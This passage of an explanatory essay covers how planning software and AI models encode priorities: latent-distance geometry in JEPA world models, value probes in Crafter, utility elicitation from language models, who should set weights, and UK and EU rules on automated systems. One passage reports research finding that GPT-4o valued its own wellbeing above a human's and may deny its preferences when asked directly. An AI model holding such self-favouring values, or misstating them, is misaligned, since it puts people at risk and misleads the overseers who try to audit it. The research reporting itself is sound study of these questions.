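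The problem can also arise without any wall. Suppose a robot must turn a block to match a picture, and its latent representation has only two numbers. The first is the position of the robot's arm in centimetres. The second is the angle of the block in degrees, divided by 100. Plan A turns the block exactly right but leaves the arm 3 cm from where it is in the picture. Plan B puts the arm in the right place and leaves the block 90 degrees out. The costs are:

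- Plan A: 3² + 0² = **9**
- Plan B: 0² + 0.9² = **0.81**

The planner picks plan B and fails because the network encodes the angle at such a small scale that it hardly affects the distance. No information about the angle is lost, since multiplying the second number by 100 recovers it.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule by dividing the squared distance into contributions from separate directions in the latent space. On average each direction contributes 2λ, where λ is the variance of the network's outputs along it. Directions with more variance therefore count for more. The variances act as weights, like those in the flood team's formula, except that nobody chose them. The paper also proves that a simple decoder can recover the state exactly from a representation whose distances have almost no correlation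 with distances in the real task.

They then measured the effect in LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA published in 2026 that several research groups have studied. For pairs of images, they compared the latent distance with the distance between the physical states, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Across five simulated tasks, LeWM's correlation ranged from 0.00 for moving a cube to 0.52 for a maze. It was 0.13 for pushing a T-shaped block to a target. DINO-WM, which plans with image features from a separate, previously trained network, reached 0.70 on the same task, but in their set-up it took about 75 times as long to plan.

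Hu and colleagues added a term to LeWM's training that rewards agreement between the two kinds of distance. Success rose on every task, by between 2.5 and 10.2 percentage points when averaged over different amounts of planning time. A control version, trained only to make the physical state easy to decode, had less consistent gains. The added term returns a value judgement to people, because someone has to choose which physical variables count. Hu and colleagues also rescale these variables to have similar spreads, which gives them roughly equal weight by default but doesn't make a centimetre and a degree equally important.

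### Comparing planning costs with outcomes

To find out how much this matters when a machine plans, researchers can rank several candidate plans from the same starting point by the planner's cost, run each in a simulator, and rank them again by how they turned out. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with LeWM and the T-shaped block.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, drew 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs and found an average correlation of 0.28 between planning cost and real cost. In a separate test on 15 pairs, they tracked this correlation as the planner searched, starting with random plans and gradually narrowing to those with the lowest planning cost. The correlation was 0.40 at the start, 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final 30 candidates. The planner could therefore separate poor plans from decent ones,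 but its ranking of the final candidates was close to random.

The mathematics in the paper helps to explain this. Suppose the latent distance between two states is always at least μ times and at most L times the real distance, and the network's prediction of where a plan ends is off by at most ε. Then the planner is certain to rank plan i above plan j if

μ × cost(j) > L × cost(i) + 2ε

If predictions are perfect (ε = 0), μ is 1 and L is 2, a plan with a real cost of 1 is certain to rank ahead of any plan with a real cost above 2, but could lose to one with a real cost of 1.9. Among random plans, most differences in real cost may be large enough for the planner's distance to rank the plans correctly. But the search removes the bad plans, and those that remain differ too little for the distance to rank them reliably.

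Whether this does harm depends on how good the finalists are. If all 30 would do the job, a random pick among them is fine. Wang and colleagues trained a second version of LeWM that also had to work out which action connects two states. After one pass through the training data, it succeeded in 92.7% of trials, against 49.3% for the original, although its correlation among the finalists was still about zero. After ten passes the gap was smaller, with the second version succeeding in 98.7% of trials against LeWM's published 96%.

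In *D-JEPA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where the final choice between plans did affect success. They took the four plans that LeWM scored best at each of 96 starts and kept the 34 shortlists that contained both successes and failures. Within these, LeWM ranked a failing plan above a successful one in 49% of the possible pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Another model, TD-JEPA, did so in 38%. At eight of the 96 starts, each model's top-ranked plan failed although a successful plan was available.

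Liu and colleagues then ran candidate plans in the simulator, labelled them as successes or failures, and trained a small network to correct the ranking. They capped the correction so that it can change the order of plans with similar scores but can't overturn a large difference. On 256 new starts, the corrected system succeeded in 87.9% of cases, against 83.6% for LeWM and 77.0% for TD-JEPA. On a physical robot arm with a different world model, a similar correction raised successes from 64 to 81 in 100 trials. They also tested the approach on seven difficult driving scenes with 32 possible paths each. Every scene included a path that would have earned the full 100 points on a driving score. The original model's choices averaged 57, and the corrected choices averaged 95.

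Lin and Zhao report much closer agreement between LeWM's planning cost and the physical cost. They ran the same 63 plans for each model at each of 2,048 starts, and the correlation was 0.85 both for the block and for a task with two rooms. With their own training method, the figures were 0.91 and 0.93. The 0.85 doesn't contradict the 0.28 in the earlier experiment, because the conditions differed. Lin and Zhao trained LeWM for 50 passes through the data instead of one. The two experiments also chose different measures of a good outcome, since the "real cost" in the earlier one included the position and speed of the pushing tool as well as the position and angle of the block.

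Their design also separates the two sources of error. For the block, wrong predictions of where plans would end reduced the ranking's accuracy slightly more than the distance measure did. In the two rooms, the distance measure reduced it more, as the example of the wall would suggest. An approver who sees only the overall figure can't tell whether a machine needs a better forecast or a better measure of value.

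A planner can also find errors that ordinary testing misses, because it searches for whatever scores well. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took recorded actions and nudged each one to bring the model's predicted result closer to the recorded result. In the simulator, the nudged actions led to results that were farther from the recorded ones on average, although the model had scored these actions as better. Penalising this pattern in training raised LeWM's success rate from 59% to 65% at moving a cube and from 81% to 83% with the T-shaped block.

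All these comparisons require trying every plan from the same starting point, which a flood team can't do with a real river. An approver can ask for the test to be run in simulation, and should ask for the definition of real cost and for results among the finalists as well as among random plans.

### Changing one feature at a time

Rank correlations show how often a learned measure of value is wrong, but not what it responds to. An inspector can investigate that by changing one feature of a situation, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the value rises or falls.

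*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the critic in software that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player earns 1 point the first time it achieves each of 22 things, such as collecting wood or finding a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points whenever its health goes up or down. The software doesn't plan ahead with a separate world model. Its critic estimates the discounted sum of future rewards, the same kind of quantity as Dreamer's V.

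They recorded 10,000 games and edited states taken from them. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so they made four versions of each of 3,483 states, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic had learned this rule, it should give the version with both the highest value, and it did in 95.6% of states. A similar test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, gave the expected result in 87.7% of 6,567 states. The critic also valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases. In 82% of cases, visible water added the most value when the player was both thirsty and in poor health.

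In the same experiment, Naderi and colleagues took an early and a late moment from each game and swapped the player's belongings. In 89% of games, the critic assigned both moments a lower value with the late belongings than with the early ones. It apparently treats having many belongings as a sign that most of the points are gone. That is usually reasonable, but it means that giving the player a useful tool can lower the value the critic assigns to the player's situation.

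In 69% of games the player walked into lava, which ends the game. The reward function explains why this could be the better option. It subtracts 0.1 for each unit of health lost and adds 0.1 for each unit regained, but the gain comes later and so counts for less. With γ at 0.99 and a recovery ten steps after the loss, the net result is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once a player has collected nearly everything, it can expect small losses like this if it carries on, while walking into lava carries no penalty. Just before the player entered the lava, the critic's estimate was below zero in 72% of cases. The designers of the reward had left dying out of it, as the flood team's designers might leave out waiting, although nobody had decided that dying was acceptable. When Naderi and colleagues trained a new player with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did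 better at the two hardest tasks.

An inspector could test a flood planner in the same way. If the planner has a trained value function, adding a person to a roof should lower the value of a state in which no boat is on its way, and replacing a resident with a crew member should change that value only as much as the team intends. However, the inspector must know the right order in advance, and will learn nothing about features that nobody thought to change. Naderi and colleagues could edit their states cleanly because Crafter stores them as symbols, but camera images are harder to alter without changing something else. They also tested only one trained player and chose most of their states from moments just before a success, so the high percentages apply to situations the software handled well.

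### Values inferred from language models

Large language models can also act as planners, reading a description of a situation and writing out what to do. Such a model may have no reward function or goal picture for the task, in which case its priorities are whatever it learned in training. An outside observer can find them only by looking at what the model chooses.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Each question described two states of the world, labelled A and B, and the model had to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. Models may favour a letter regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers asked each question many times and in both orders, and counted a model that always answered A as indifferent.

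From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. They assumed that the utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it is 84%. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. The largest models also contradicted themselves in fewer than 1% of triples, where a contradiction means preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

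To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities. For N units of some good X, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of another. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

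The ten-to-one figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). With d at 0.23, the rate is about 1.26 to 1 when a is 1 and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. A small a means that the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, so even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. The rate could therefore reflect strong favouritism or weak sensitivity to quantities, which someone planning a rescue would need to correct in different ways.

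Other researchers found that the preferences can change with wording, context and language. When critics reran the test with a reworded question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' rankings of countries shift with the context of deployment. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for an inconvenience to the user, such as lost time. Translating the question from English almost always raised the price, in some cases by a factor of up to 100. Llama accepted between €1 and €10 and gave steady answers under every other variation, but in Chinese it turned down anything below €1,000.

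The instruction to pick A or B also creates some of the apparent firmness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, they gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A rescue planner often can't decline to choose, so forced choices still help predict what it will do. But a forced choice may be nearly random, and a small change in the description of the emergency could reverse it.

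Models' answers can still be consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, and a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. This is compatible with the evidence on wording, because a model can answer consistently while the form of the question stays the same. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's choices may come from several different rankings, which would make any single exchange rate an average over them. A table of exchange rates measured with one questionnaire therefore gives an approver only weak evidence about a planner that will receive radio messages, sensor readings and orders from a tired team leader. The test has to use the messages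 the planner will receive, in all the languages the team speaks.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by letting the language model propose plans and predict their results, while a written value function ranks them. An inspector can then read the weights. The problem returns if a language model also sets the weights, for instance by turning the leader's description of what matters into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems that do this and reports that no single stable scale of value, in dollars, could reproduce the models' average judgements.

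## Deciding who may set the priorities

Several people could have chosen the weights in the flood team's formula: an engineer at the software company, a manager at the rescue service, the team leader on the night, a regulator, or the residents of the town. Each has some claim to make the choice, but they differ in what they know, how fast they can decide, whether they are accountable for the result, and whether they will bear its consequences.

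### Five candidates

Designers set some of the priorities before anyone else sees the software, because they choose what the world model contains. They also know what a weight does in practice and could warn a leader about side effects, such as the hidden preference for speed in Semantic World Models. But a designer doesn't know the town and probably won't face an inquiry if somebody drowns. And if one company supplies forty rescue services, one engineer's guess about how much waiting matters affects who waits in forty districts, where it will look like a technical setting.

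The organisation that uses the system can set the priorities in advance and without hurry. A rescue service has records of earlier floods, employs the crews whose injuries the formula counts, and can give all its teams the same rule. But it also has its own interests. Its budget includes fuel and overtime but not the harm to a resident stranded on a roof overnight. When Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, people outside the company bore part of the added risk.

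A team leader knows the current situation. If a nursing home's generator fails, the leader can raise the priority of the home's street within a minute of hearing about it, which no committee could do. The leader is also responsible for what the team does, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for priorities they had no power to change.

However, leaders differ in how much weight they give to long waits. One leader leaves w, the points lost for each person left waiting over three hours, at 1, and the boats follow plan A. On the next shift, a leader who feels more strongly about waiting sets w at 2, which is past the tipping point of 1.5, so the boats follow plan B. Neither leader has made a mistake, but whether two residents spend half the night on a roof depends on who is on duty.

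Legislators and regulators can remove that kind of unevenness because their rules bind every team. They also have a better claim than the others to decide for people who never agreed to anything, since they debate in public and voters can replace the government. But they are slow. The UK Parliament passed a law on self-driving vehicles in May 2024, and more than two years later ministers were still consulting on what "safe" should mean. Their rules are also general, and no legislature could specify how many points a three-hour wait in a particular street is worth.

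The people affected have the most at stake. Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, someone stranded on a roof by a flood can't choose another rescue service, so the usual signs of consent are missing. Residents also know things that outsiders don't, such as which neighbour depends on an oxygen machine. But the team can't consult them during a flood, and each has a reason to put their own street first. Surveys and workshops can gather residents' views beforehand, though the people who take part may not be the ones most at risk.

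*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives a longer list of groups whose values might count. It distinguishes between the individuals affected by a system's decisions, the majority of the population, and vulnerable groups. The distinction matters in a flood because most residents could sensibly prefer a rule that reaches the most people early, but that rule would tend to leave people who can't climb out of a window until last.

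### Dividing the work down a hierarchy

These candidates don't have to compete for one decision, because a hierarchy contains many. In the five-level team, each node already works to success criteria set by the node above. The pattern can also continue upwards, with the organisation above the leader and the law above the organisation. For the flood team, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
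|---|---|---|
| The greatest danger to which a rescue service may expose its crews | Legislator or regulator | Years before the flood |
| The 50 points for an injury, and the range within which a leader may set w | The rescue service, after asking crews and residents | Before the flood season |
| The value of w | Team leader | During the flood |
| Which boats go to which streets | Task manager software | Every few minutes |
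| The course each boat takes | Boat crew or steering software | Continuously |

Further down the table, the decision-maker knows more about the case and has less freedom. The range for w needs care because a leader who may choose any value from 1 to 2 can change which plan the boats follow in this flood, while one limited to values between 1 and 1.4 can't. The rescue service could rerun past floods across the whole range and count how often the winning plan changes. If it almost never changes, leaders are responsible for a setting that has almost no effect. If it changes in most floods, residents still depend heavily on who is on duty.

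Values can get lost as tasks are passed down to lower nodes. Suppose the leader raises w because the people on the roofs are getting cold. The task manager turns this into a success criterion for one boat: bring everyone in a certain street out within three hours. The boat's node has the deadline but not the 50 points for an injury, so it can't work out that it should miss the deadline if the only quick way in is through fast water. A superior node has to pass down the other side of the trade-off as well, or at least a limit on the risk.

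Defaults create a second gap. A node may rank its plans by criteria from its superior or by criteria stored in its own database, which may well date from the original design. If a superior leaves something out of an order, the node uses the designer's priorities instead, and the leader may assume that the software is applying the leader's own.

### Tracing a decision to a person

Legal authorities generally presume that people are responsible for what an automated system does. For a team that reallocates its own tasks, this means that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action of the team to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies it. The requirement includes role-holders, meaning whoever occupies a post at the time, such as the duty flood officer, because people change shifts and leave jobs.

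A hierarchy makes this easier because each node reports to only one node at the level above, so every order has a single source. But the structure is only useful to an inquiry if the software records, for each ranking, the plans it compared, the predictions, the weights in force, and who set each weight and when. An inquiry into the two residents who waited could then establish that an engineer wrote the formula, that the service's operations director approved the 50, and that the duty officer left w at 1 at 9.40 pm.

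Priorities are harder to trace to a person in a trained system. Nobody chose the variances that act as weights in a JEPA, so the responsible person has to be whoever approved the network for use. That person needs to understand that approving the network included accepting its ranking of outcomes. Even with hand-built software, an inquiry may trace the priorities only as far as the company, as the NTSB did in its report on the Tempe crash.

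Identifying the person responsible for a weight also doesn't prove that they could have acted differently. A leader at the top of the organisation chart may have had no practical way to inspect hundreds of rankings an hour, and may never have learned that the weight w existed. If the requirement is to do more than supply somebody to blame, the person an inquiry identifies for each weight should have had the knowledge and authority to change it.

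In some teams, the leader is also the person whom the priorities affect. Suppose a health provider leases a care robot to an elderly person who lives alone and gives the robot its instructions. The robot may offer medicine but can't force the person to take it, which would be assault. After a refusal it might offer again in five minutes, and after a set number of refusals it alerts a medical professional. Setting a low number gives priority to the person's health over their privacy and independence, and setting a high number does the reverse. The person decides whether to refuse each offer, but the provider or the manufacturer may have set the number, and an inquiry would need to know who did.

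### Whether a machine can hold values at all

The division of work described so far assumes that people can turn their values into numbers for software to apply. Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, doubt this for an important class of values. They distinguish between goals, legal principles and values in teams of people and robots. A goal is a predefined aim, such as defusing a bomb. Legal principles limit how the team may pursue it, for example by ruling out any loss of life. Values concern what is worth pursuing, and they can conflict. Someone guided by a social value might favour defusing the bomb at the cost of one life if this saves many others, while someone guided by a team value might accept a death as long as the team can continue its mission.

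Hunt and colleagues think people and robots can share goals and legal principles, because people may be able to write both down. They would leave social values to the people who take part in the system, oversee it or regulate it. They doubt that anyone can define these values clearly enough for a machine to judge an action by them, because the values are shared preferences whose implications vary with context. Software that simulates an action's consequences doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to specify which consequences are good. When the values behind a goal conflict, Hunt and colleagues would have the teammates negotiate or a higher authority step in.

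This position faces a difficulty, because a robot with goals usually needs priorities among them, and priorities contain values, as the flood team's 50 does. Hunt and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they make people responsible for expressing values as goal priorities that suit the context. The disagreement is therefore more practical than it first appears, because between human decisions, a machine that replans every few seconds will apply priorities to situations that the person who set those priorities hadn't seen.

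The line between principles and values is also less sharp than they suggest. They describe legal principles as either valid or invalid, and values as open to trade-offs. But UK law will count a vehicle as travelling "legally" if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, and somebody has to judge what is acceptable. The paper argues for its position and outlines an experiment in which people and wheeled robots search an area together. The experiment is about how teammates could measure trust in one another, so its results wouldn't settle whether anyone can codify social values.

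Tzeng and Dignum disagree. They argue that people can't anticipate every situation in which a machine will act, so a machine with only goals will eventually lack guidance. They want machines to represent values, reason about them over long periods and adapt as those values change. They acknowledge problems with each existing method.

Rules are the most transparent because anyone can read them. For example, a rule that doctors may not share a patient's records without consent protects privacy. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee the exceptions and decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict. Utility functions, which work like the value functions in this field, handle trade-offs better but have the same problem with exceptions. They can also miss compensation over time if they score each action separately. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of someone who normally cycles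 to work, drives in a storm, and makes up for it by giving up a weekend trip by car.

The flood team could have the same problem in reverse. Plan A might rank first every night for a week and leave the same two houses waiting each time. Each night's ranking would be correct by the formula, which doesn't account for previous nights. If someone thought of it, the designers could add a term for how long each street had waited on those nights.

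The third method is to learn values from data or from people's behaviour. Developers then don't have to write the rules by hand, but it is hard to confirm which value the software has learned, and biased data can produce unfair decisions.

One of Tzeng and Dignum's examples supports the sceptics. Two people may both care about the good of the community, yet one defends a factory because it brings jobs while the other opposes it because it pollutes. Giving "community" a large weight wouldn't help a planner choose between them. They accept that abstract values need concrete definitions, that researchers have reached no consensus on how to model conflicts between values, and that combining different people's values is partly a question of social choice, which optimisation can't answer.

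They also think some machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners and factory robot arms, can do without values. This is plausible for an arm behind a fence, but not for one that works with a person, because the person's physical strain has to be weighed against speed.

Both sides leave people to decide whose values count, but they differ mainly over what the machine should do in a case nobody foresaw. On the first view, it should refer the conflict to a person. This takes time, and a leader with two hundred referrals will start approving them unread. On the second view, the machine should work out what the values imply and adjust. But if it adjusts its own weights, an inquiry may find that no person set w at 9.40. Anyone who has to meet the traceability requirement can combine the two views by having the software propose a new weight, with its reasons, and a person with the authority to change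 the weight accept or reject the proposal. If there is no time for this, the machine must use a fallback that the person approved beforehand.

### The UK's safety principles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns the main value judgement about self-driving vehicles to a government minister and Parliament. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard. The Secretary of State for Transport must clarify that standard in a statement of safety principles, after consulting bodies that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. The principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall.

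The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until then. But a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it, so the first version will get more scrutiny than later ones.

The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" of good repute and good financial standing, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still passes the test. A public register will name this entity. The government may require the entity to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. This comes close to the traceability requirement, but the individual would answer for the accuracy of the information and not necessarily for the vehicle's priorities.

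In June 2026 the government published a draft statement with ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The Law Commissions, official bodies that review the law, had earlier put forward three candidates:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
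- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents to the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points. The department argues that its chosen standard is already higher than average human driving, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the vehicles and the improvement in road safety it expects from them. Critics replied that the standard is unambitious for machines that don't get tired. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. The department also commissioned six public workshops, where participants moderately supported the standard and were more accepting once they understood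 that it was higher than average.

The principles narrow the designers' freedom but don't supply any weights. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it because early fleets will be too small to test it. Principle 6 says that vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose a fleet prevents 30 deaths a year among people in cars and causes 5 more among cyclists. Total deaths fall by 25, but the draft doesn't specify whether the increase for cyclists is disproportionate. The manufacturer has to choose how much room its cars give cyclists long before anyone can count these deaths.

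The ten principles also leave out explainability, which the department prefers to cover in other parts of the regulatory framework. The department wants to judge vehicles mainly by their behaviour. A vehicle might therefore satisfy the principles without anyone outside the company having read its weights.

Organisations sent 65 of the 80 responses to the department's earlier call for evidence, according to its summary of responses, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), so the respondents were not a cross-section of road users. The organisations included 11 safety and road user groups, 9 insurers and 7 developers or manufacturers. The table of respondents lists no disability group, although draft principle 7 includes disabled people among those around whom vehicles should take particular care. A few respondents wanted more democratic scrutiny of how the government applies the principles,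 and others objected to relying so heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases.

None of this regulates vehicles yet. In June 2026, the official text showed the relevant sections of the Act as not in force. The consultation closed on 9 September, as the law firm CMS notes in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) to Parliament's Transport Committee.

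### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, and its oversight rules concentrate on the person who supervises one in use. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the designers of a high-risk system must make effective human oversight possible. The provider, roughly the company that supplies the system, has to build in the necessary measures or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

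- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt it in a safe state

Article 14 gives these people no express say over the priorities. A flood team leader could use it to reject plan A, but could raise w only if the provider has included a control for it. Without one, the planner would keep ranking plans by the old weights after every rejection. Halting the planner isn't neutral, because the people on the roofs would have to wait while somebody drew up a plan by hand.

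The flood planner would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* notes that Annex III of the Act lists systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among calls for them. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they form part of certain regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible.

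The amendment also changes who has to comply. Machinery, which includes many industrial robots, moves to a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate rules on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk model on the market before the deadline can generally keep supplying that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies will therefore need to know whether a new set of weights counts as a significant change, because new weights alone can make a planner favour different people.

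For regulated products, the classification depends partly on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union's new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A task manager whose only stated purpose is efficiency doesn't meet the first part of this definition. It could still meet the second, but if it works exactly as designed and accepts too much risk to save time, it hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

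Under the UK law, the government and Parliament will set a general standard before a vehicle may drive itself, while under the EU law, people will be able to refuse what a particular system proposes. Anyone who builds a planner for either market still has to choose the weights or decide whom to ask about them.

### Letting drivers choose

Some car makers let the driver set some of the priorities. In October 2025 Tesla released a speed profile called Mad Max for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. A mode of that name had appeared in testing in 2018 and disappeared after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately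 Triggers NHTSA Investigation*.

After drivers reported on social media that cars in the new mode could exceed the speed limit, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information. It also said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Shepardson, 2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), it was reviewing 58 reports of traffic safety violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures cover all of FSD, so they don't show how much risk the new mode adds.

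There is a reasonable case for letting drivers choose. They know whether they are late for a flight or have a carsick child in the back, they accept a risk to themselves, and US regulators hold them responsible for the driving anyway. In these respects a driver is much like the leader of a small team. But the driver's consent doesn't cover anyone else on the road. Suppose a faster profile raises a car's speed from 65 to 75 mph on a 30-mile stretch. The driver arrives 3.7 minutes earlier, while people in other cars bear part of the extra danger. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car carries a third more of it into any collision at full speed.

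The driver also has less choice than it seems. Tesla sets the speeds and lane changes for each option on the menu, and a driver who picks one may not know what gap the car will leave to the vehicle in front. NHTSA's statement identifies a responsible person, which meets the traceability requirement, but that person didn't design the options.

The UK Act would treat a self-driving car differently. The first draft principle covers speed limits, so a profile that broke them would be hard to authorise, and the minister could suspend an authorisation over a single traffic infraction. The entity behind the car would be responsible for its continued compliance. FSD with a supervising driver falls outside this scheme, because the Act doesn't count a car as travelling autonomously while someone is monitoring it and ready to intervene.

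A manufacturer could instead divide the settings menu by who bears the consequences. How gently the car pulls away mostly affects the people inside it, so there is little reason to stop the driver from choosing. Its speed past a school or its distance from a cyclist affects people who had no say in the settings, so a public authority has a much better claim than the driver to set those limits.

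## Combining several aims into one ranking

Whoever has the authority to set a planner's priorities must still write them as a rule that software can apply. They choose which outcomes to score, then a scale for each score, then a way to combine the scores into one ranking. With the flood team's three plans, the way of combining the scores can exclude a plan whatever the weights are, although people who argue about priorities usually argue about weights.

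### Outcomes, units and ranges

The list of outcomes should cover what people care about without counting anything twice. The flood formula counts some rescues twice. Bringing a resident in within the hour instead of after four hours earns a plan 1 point and avoids a 1-point penalty, for a gain of 2 points, whereas the gain over a two-hour rescue is only 1. The team may well want this weighting, but somebody should choose it deliberately. Adding a column for boats in use would be harder to justify, because boats matter only for the rescues they make possible, which the formula already counts.

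The right size for a weight depends on the unit of the quantity it multiplies. The flood team's 50 points per expected injury is the same as half a point per percentage point of risk. If a programmer switches the risk column from fractions to percentages, so that plan A's 0.01 becomes 1, but leaves the weight at 50, plan A's penalty for injuries rises from half a point to 50 points. The plan with the lowest risk will then almost always rank first, however few people it reaches.

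How much a quantity varies between the plans matters as much as its unit. Injuries have the least influence on the ranking of these three plans, even though their weight of 50, by far the largest number in the formula, makes them look like the team's top priority. The chance of an injury varies only from 1% to 3%, which moves the score by 1 point, while the number of people reached and the number left waiting each move it by 2 points. On a faster river, where the chance of an injury might vary from 1% to 21%, the same weight would move the score by 10 points and probably decide the ranking.

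The same caution applies to published weights. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes driving software that learns from the reward

R = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned

where R_base covers safety and R_learned reflects the preferences of human annotators. (A third term, for explicit ethical theories, is inactive by default.) The paper calls the learned preferences the dominant signal, but the two weights alone can't establish that. If R_base ran from −100 to 0 and R_learned from −1 to 1, safety could move the total by 30 points and the annotators' preferences by only 1.4.

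Engineers often handle mixed units by rescaling each column so that the worst plan on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. Weights of 2 for people reached, 1 for low risk and 2 for short waits then reproduce the flood team's margins exactly, with plan A at 3, plan B at 2 and plan C at 1.9. Suppose the software then adds a plan D, which reaches nobody within the hour, has a 1% chance of an injury and leaves two people waiting. Nobody would choose it, since plan A is at least as good in every column. But it stretches the scale for people reached from 4–6 to 0–6, so the difference between reaching four people and reaching six shrinks to a third of what it was. Plan B now scores 3.33 and plan A still scores 3, so the boats set out on plan B only because plan D was added to the list. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance, say at 0 and 20 for people reached, prevents this.

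### Four ways to combine the scores

In a weighted sum, such as the flood team's formula, enough of one good thing can always make up for a loss of another. Every unit also counts the same, so the second person left waiting counts as much as the first. A sum over people does not reflect how harm is distributed among them. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) warns that software designed to minimise the number of crashes could shift danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

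A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks plans by the most important aim and looks at the next aim only to break ties. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) mentions a planner of this kind, which ranks road users and reduces the collision risk for each in turn. The rule assumes that no gain on a lower aim can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. If avoiding injuries came first, the flood planner would reject a plan that raised the risk of injury from 1% to 1.01%, even if it reached a hundred more people.

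Predicted numbers rarely tie exactly, so lower aims in a priority order hardly ever affect the ranking. Designers can treat close values as ties, but then the ranking may be circular. Suppose risks within one percentage point of each other count as equal, and the plan that reaches more people wins a tie. Plan A has a risk of 1% and reaches four people, plan B has a risk of 1.8% and reaches five, and plan C has a risk of 2.6% and reaches six. B beats A and C beats B on people reached, but A beats C on risk. The winner then depends on the order in which the software compares the plans.

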